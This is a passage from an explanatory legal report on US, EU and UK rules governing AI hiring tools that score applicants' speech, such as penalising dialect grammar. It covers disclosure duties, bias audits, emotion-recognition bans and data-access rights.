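The EEOC has also been withdrawing its older guidelines. One set that matters for speech is the Uniform Guidelines of 1978, which tell employers how to prove that a selection test with an adverse impact measures something the job needs. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the agency planned to rescind its interpretation of them in a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal had gone to the White House for review by October. Without the guidelines, employers would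 still have to justify such a test in court, but they would have less official advice on how to do it.

The other set, from 1980, defines national origin discrimination to include unequal treatment of people who have a national group's linguistic characteristics. It lists rejecting someone for a foreign accent among the practices the EEOC will investigate carefully. The agency scheduled the document for withdrawal in July 2026, citing a different passage, which presumes that English-only rules for staff can break the law. Withdrawing the whole document would also remove the plainest federal statement that accent falls under national origin, though court rulings to that effect would remain.

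### What applicants and states can still do

None of these steps changed Title VII. A Justice Department opinion can't amend a statute, overrule the Supreme Court or bind judges, as Husch Blackwell explains. Applicants can still sue for disparate impact after filing a charge and receiving a right-to-sue letter, which the EEOC was expected to issue for the charges it closed. But an individual who sues alone must pay for experts and fight for data that a federal investigation might have obtained. Employers are also likely to repeat the opinion's arguments in court, and the Supreme Court could eventually accept them.

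The opinion expressly does not address disparate impact by age, so its reasoning does not cover the claim that more than 15,000 people have joined against Workday. It also does not address the ADA, where Congress wrote the rule on screening out disabled applicants into the statute itself. In late 2026, a deaf applicant with an inaccurate transcript therefore has a stronger legal position than a Black applicant whose dialect lowered their score, even if the same model scored both.

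States can enforce their own discrimination laws whatever the federal government does, and D.K. filed under both Colorado and federal law. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that a Connecticut law in force since October 1, 2026 prevents employers from using AI as a defence to a discrimination claim. Employers there can't avoid liability by blaming a vendor's model, but applicants must still prove that discrimination took place. To do that, they need to know that software scored them and what it measured. Several states and cities have begun to require employers to tell them.

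## Rules on disclosure, audits and high-risk hiring tools

Some newer laws regulate the hiring software itself, so they can help an applicant who has no evidence of discrimination. Most require the employer either to tell applicants something about the software or to compare its results across groups. In the 120-applicant example, the model gave 10 extra points to everyone who spoke a standard variety, and the two racial groups still did equally well. An employer could use that model, obey almost every American rule described below and never tell applicants about the 10 points. Applicants in Europe have a better chance of finding out, mainly because they have stronger rights to their own data.

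### Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act*, in force since 2020, applies specifically to recorded interviews. Before using AI to analyse an interview for a job in Illinois, an employer must tell the applicant, explain how the AI works and "what general types of characteristics it uses", and get the applicant's consent.

An employer could probably satisfy the Act's disclosure requirement by writing that the software assesses communication and problem solving from the words in each answer. That description would be equally true whether or not the model marks down "we was". If applicants refuse, the employer cannot use AI to evaluate them, but the Act does not require it to consider them another way.

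The Act also lets applicants have their recordings, including backups, deleted within 30 days. This protects their privacy, but an applicant who suspects an unfair score would destroy the best evidence of it by requesting deletion. The Act gives applicants no right to their score, or to a copy of the recording before it is deleted.

A later addition, the Illinois General Assembly's *Report of demographic data*, has required some employers since 2022 to report the race and ethnicity of the applicants they advance, reject and hire. It applies only to employers that rely "solely" on AI to decide who gets an in-person interview. The Illinois Department of Commerce and Economic Opportunity (2023) had received no data when it first reported on the scheme, and it received none for the next two years, according to its letter of June 2024 and its *2024 Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act Report*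 (2025). Employers may well be using such software but having a recruiter look at the results, which exempts them. The data would have shown no racial gap in the 120-applicant example anyway.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0804* goes further. Since January 1, 2026, it has barred employers from using AI in hiring and other employment decisions in ways that discriminate against a protected class, even unintentionally. It also bars them from using zip codes as a proxy for a protected class. Legislators evidently understood that a neutral-looking feature can stand in for race, but they named no other proxy. Penalizing dialect would break the law only if it harmed a protected class, and in the example it harms two racial groups equally.

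The same statute's provision on language concerns what employees speak among themselves when they are not carrying out their duties. It defines a language as a native tongue, "such as Polish, Spanish, or Chinese", and excludes slang. An employer who mistook African American English for slang would conclude that the provision does not protect it.

Employers must also give notice that they are using AI. In May 2026, the Illinois Department of Human Rights' *Notice of Proposed Amendments* (2026) set out what that notice would have to contain. The draft listed the analysis of "word choice, or voice" in interviews and transcripts among the uses that require notice. Employers would have had to name the vendor, the product, the jobs concerned and the kinds of data collected, but not the features or their weights. Even a product name can be useful, because an applicant who knew that an employer used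 HireVue could look up HireVue's published guide and find the item on "appropriate communication style".

The department withdrew the draft within a month and cancelled the public hearing, according to Seyfarth's *Illinois Department of Human Rights Temporarily Withdraws Proposed Rules* (2026). The duty to give notice remained, but employers no longer had draft rules on how to meet it.

### New York City's bias audits

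The New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked the tool within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the audit. The detailed rules, set out in the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), took effect on July 5, 2023. They require the auditor of a scoring tool to find the median score of all applicants and calculate each group's scoring rate, which is the share of the group that scored above the median. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get an impact ratio.

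The auditor must do this for men and women, for seven racial and ethnic categories, and for combinations such as Asian women. In the 120-applicant example, the median score is 65, and half of each racial group scores above it, so the ratio is 1.0. Comparing applicants by how they speak would again give a ratio of 0.5, but the rules don't require that comparison, and the employer probably wouldn't have the data.

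The rules illustrate the calculation with a score for "culture fit", a vague criterion. In this invented example, the ratio is 0.58 for White applicants and 0.33 for Asian women. The employer could keep using the score because the rules set no minimum ratio. The auditor also doesn't have to ask what "culture fit" means or whether it relates to the job.

The method can miss racial gaps too. In public comments collected on the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* page, the auditing company Holistic AI warned that the calculation could give misleading results when scores cluster around two values. Suppose 100 people apply from each of two groups. Half of the first group score 90, half of the second score 60, and everyone else scores 40. The median is 50 and half of each group scores above it, so the ratio is 1.0. But an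 employer that advances everyone above 80 would take 50 people from the first group and none from the second.

When a tool sorts people into categories, auditors compare how many from each group reach each category, which avoids this problem. DCI Consulting Group's *New York City Local Law 144 "Bias Audit" for HireVue* (2023), which Pfizer published, covers a HireVue assessment with three tiers. It shows that Pfizer sets its cutoff between the bottom tier and the other two. Applicants can learn something from this about how Pfizer uses the score, but not what would put them in the bottom tier.

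Many employers can avoid an audit. The law applies only if the employer relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. It doesn't cover a recruiter who gives the score and the résumé equal weight. The rules also exclude the output of transcription software, so nobody has to publish word error rates for different accents. If transcription errors lowered a whole racial group's scores, an audit of the final score might detect the difference, but it would not show the cause.

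A Cornell University study from the law's first year found published audits from only 18 of 391 employers, as Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports. The other 373 were not necessarily breaking the law, since some may not have used a tool it covers. Penalties of $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones are unlikely to worry a large company much.

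Applicants who live in the city must get at least ten business days' notice that lists the qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. Listing "communication" would probably meet this requirement. The notice must also include instructions for requesting a different selection process, if one is available, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

The audit's racial categories come from federal workforce reports known as EEO-1. In July 2026, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission proposed to end those reports, according to Foley & Lardner's *EEOC Moves Forward with Proposal to End EEO-1 Reporting* (2026). If the proposal became final, the city would probably have to write its own list of categories. It could then add first language, though regional dialect would be harder to define.

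### California and Colorado

California's rules on automated decisions in employment took effect on October 1, 2025 (California Civil Rights Council, *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination*, 2025). They cover software that analyses "facial expression, word choice and/or voice in online interviews" (quoted in CalChamber, *California Modifies Employment Discrimination Regulations to Include Automated-Decision Systems*). Because the list includes "word choice", the rules apply even if an employer scores only the transcript.

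The rules forbid using such software to discriminate against a group that California law already protects. Council members stressed that they were adapting existing law rather than making new law, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Hiring Bias Rules Adopted By California Civil Rights Board* (2025). A speech norm that affected all protected groups equally would therefore still be legal. Accent is a partial exception, because California's separate national-origin regulation forbids accent discrimination unless the employer proves that the accent materially interferes with the work. This is close to the *Fragante* rule, but it clearly places the burden of proof on the employer.

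California's rules may be most useful for preserving evidence. Employers must keep data from automated decisions for at least four years (Akin Gump, *California Civil Rights Council Approves Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems*, 2025). In a lawsuit, an expert could change the grammar in saved interview transcripts and run them through the model again. The state's consumer privacy law also lets applicants ask larger businesses for the personal information held about them, which should include a transcript. From January 1, 2027, rules under that law will require these businesses to explain the logic of software that replaces human judgement in hiring.

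Colorado had planned a much stronger law. Its 2024 AI Act would have required developers and employers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which it defined to include disfavouring people for their limited proficiency in English. That provision would have covered some second-language speakers, but not people who say "we was", because they are proficient in English.

That Act never took effect. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it, and a federal court suspended enforcement on April 27, 2026, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026). On May 14 the governor signed a replacement, which is due to take effect on January 1, 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). In *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*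 (2026), Levi and Ghaemmaghami attribute the change to complaints from industry and the federal government.

Colorado's new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) points out. It also drops the annual impact assessments, in which an employer might have had to record what its software rewarded. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* puts the maximum penalty at $20,000 per violation, but only the state's attorney general can enforce the law.

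Applicants gain some rights after an unfavourable decision, including the right to correct inaccurate personal information and, in some cases, to have a person reconsider it. The privacy group EPIC notes in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that many organisations are exempt. If a transcript counts as personal information, the right to correction could help an applicant whose "labels" was transcribed as "tables", but not one who said "we was" and was transcribed accurately.

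### Are applicant scores consumer reports?

Two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, are suing Eightfold, whose software assesses applicants for employers. They are relying on a much older law, the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 (Towards Justice, *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*). They allege that Eightfold secretly compiled dossiers and scored each applicant's "likelihood of success" from 0 to 5, according to National Law Review's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* (2026). If those scores are "consumer reports", like the background checks that employers buy, applicants have a right to know about them.

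This approach would avoid the problem with group averages. Someone covered by the Act can ask to see their file and dispute mistakes, whatever their race or gender. The employer must also give them a copy of the report before rejecting them because of it. An applicant might still receive only a number, with no sign that grammar had lowered it, but they would at least know that a score existed and who produced it.

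The case began in a California state court in January 2026 and moved to federal court (Akin Gump, *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use*, 2026). In April, Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the company makes software for employers' internal use and is not a consumer reporting agency (MLex, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026). The applicants can point out that the Act covers companies that evaluate information about people for others, as well as companies that collect it.

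Even a win for the applicants might not extend to interview scores. Eightfold says it only analyses information that applicants themselves provide. The applicants dispute this, but it fairly accurately describes a scored interview, where the applicant records the answer knowing that the employer will get it. This defence would therefore be stronger for HireVue than it is for Eightfold.

### The EU's high-risk rules

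The European Union's AI Act classes software for evaluating job candidates as high-risk. Vendors must manage the software's risks, document how it works, test its accuracy and design it so people can oversee it. They must also check their training data for bias, including bias that could harm fundamental rights.

That last duty is potentially broader than anything in the American rules. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids discrimination on grounds that include language and "social origin", so a vendor that took the duty seriously might have to check whether its raters marked down working-class speech. But the Act doesn't specify which groups to compare, and a vendor could well stop at race, gender and age. Vendors of recruitment software generally assess their own compliance, and they give the technical documentation to regulators on request, not to applicants.

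Employers that use a high-risk system must tell applicants so. The Act also entitles people to a clear explanation of the system's role in a decision that seriously affects them, and of the decision's main elements. An employer might answer that the applicant's communication score was too low. The courts would have to decide whether the employer must also explain what lowered the score.

The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2, 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment, so they may not yet apply when people seek jobs in late 2026.

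### Scoring tone and enthusiasm

Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Under the Commission's guidelines, which are not binding, "work" includes recruitment.

The ban covers inferring emotions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. The Act's preamble lists excitement and satisfaction as examples of emotions. A model that uses an applicant's pitch and volume to infer how enthusiastic they feel is therefore very probably illegal. Confidence is harder to classify, because it can mean a feeling or a style of speaking. Aspiring Minds scored confidence from facial movements and voice, and a vendor that did this in the EU today would take a serious legal risk.

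According to the preamble, the ban doesn't stop software from detecting a raised voice or a whisper, as long as the software doesn't use this to infer an emotion. A vendor could presumably still score pronunciation or speaking speed. Renaming "enthusiasm" as "vocal energy" shouldn't avoid the ban if the model still infers how the applicant feels, but a regulator would need access to the model to be sure whether it does.

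The ban does not cover scores based only on a transcript, even if the model detects enthusiastic words, because the Commission's guidelines do not treat written text as biometric data. The ban therefore prevents some dubious uses of the voice but does not stop employers from penalizing non-standard grammar.

### Automated decisions and personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone, and the regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. An employer can make such decisions in some circumstances, such as with the applicant's explicit consent, but the applicant can then ask for a person to intervene and can contest the result.

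A vendor can't always avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by leaving the final decision to its client. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company draws strongly on it. The same reasoning could apply to an interview score that a recruiter almost always follows.

Applicants can also ask for a copy of their personal data, whether or not the decision was automated. In 2017, the court held that a trainee accountant's exam answers and the examiner's comments on them were his personal data. An interview transcript and its score seem very similar to those answers and comments.

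Where Article 22 applies, people can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In 2025, the court explained what this means in a case about a customer in Austria whom a phone company had refused a contract after an automated credit check. The company must explain which data it used and how, and handing over a formula is not enough. It may be able to do this by showing how the result would have changed with different data. If it claims that this would reveal a trade secret, a court or regulator decides how much it must disclose.

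A Commission proposal from November 2025 may weaken these rights. It would let organisations refuse access requests that people make for purposes other than protecting their data. An applicant gathering evidence for a discrimination claim might then have trouble getting the transcript.

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but since February 2026 it has given employers more freedom to make automated decisions, except where they use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. Employers must still tell applicants about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. Applicants can still ask for their data. British courts can take account of the Austrian ruling but don't have to follow it.

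The UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, published the results of its audits of AI recruitment companies in November 2024 and made almost 300 recommendations. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, and some guessed people's gender and ethnicity, often from their names, instead of asking. The regulator warned that such guesses were not accurate enough to monitor bias. HireVue's published results raise the same concern because they partly depend on guesses from video thumbnails. The audits were mainly about privacy and did not cover tools that detect emotion in video interviews, so they provide little evidence about speech norms.

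### What an applicant can find out

The table shows what a rejected applicant could learn in December 2026 about a score that penalises "we was".

| Place | What the applicant can learn | Would it reveal the penalty? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | That AI analyses the interview, and the general characteristics it uses | Only if the employer chooses to mention grammar |
| New York City | The characteristics assessed, plus results by sex and race if the law covers the tool | Almost certainly not |
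| California | Personal data held by larger businesses, and possibly more records through a lawsuit | Possibly, if an expert can test the model |
| Colorado | Nothing yet under the new AI law | No, and probably not after January 2027 either |
| EU | The transcript and probably the score, plus an explanation if the decision was automated | Possibly, if the applicant asks about wording |
| UK | Much the same as in the EU, though the right to an explanation is less certain | Possibly, in the same way |

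In the EU and the UK, an applicant who asks "Why was my score low?" will probably get a general answer about communication. The applicant would do better to request the transcript, correct any errors, and then ask what the score would have been with "we were" instead of "we was".

The vendor could find out in seconds by running both versions through the same model, along with a few rewordings that don't change the grammar. No court has decided whether an employer must answer a question this specific, but the Austrian ruling gives applicants a good argument that it should.
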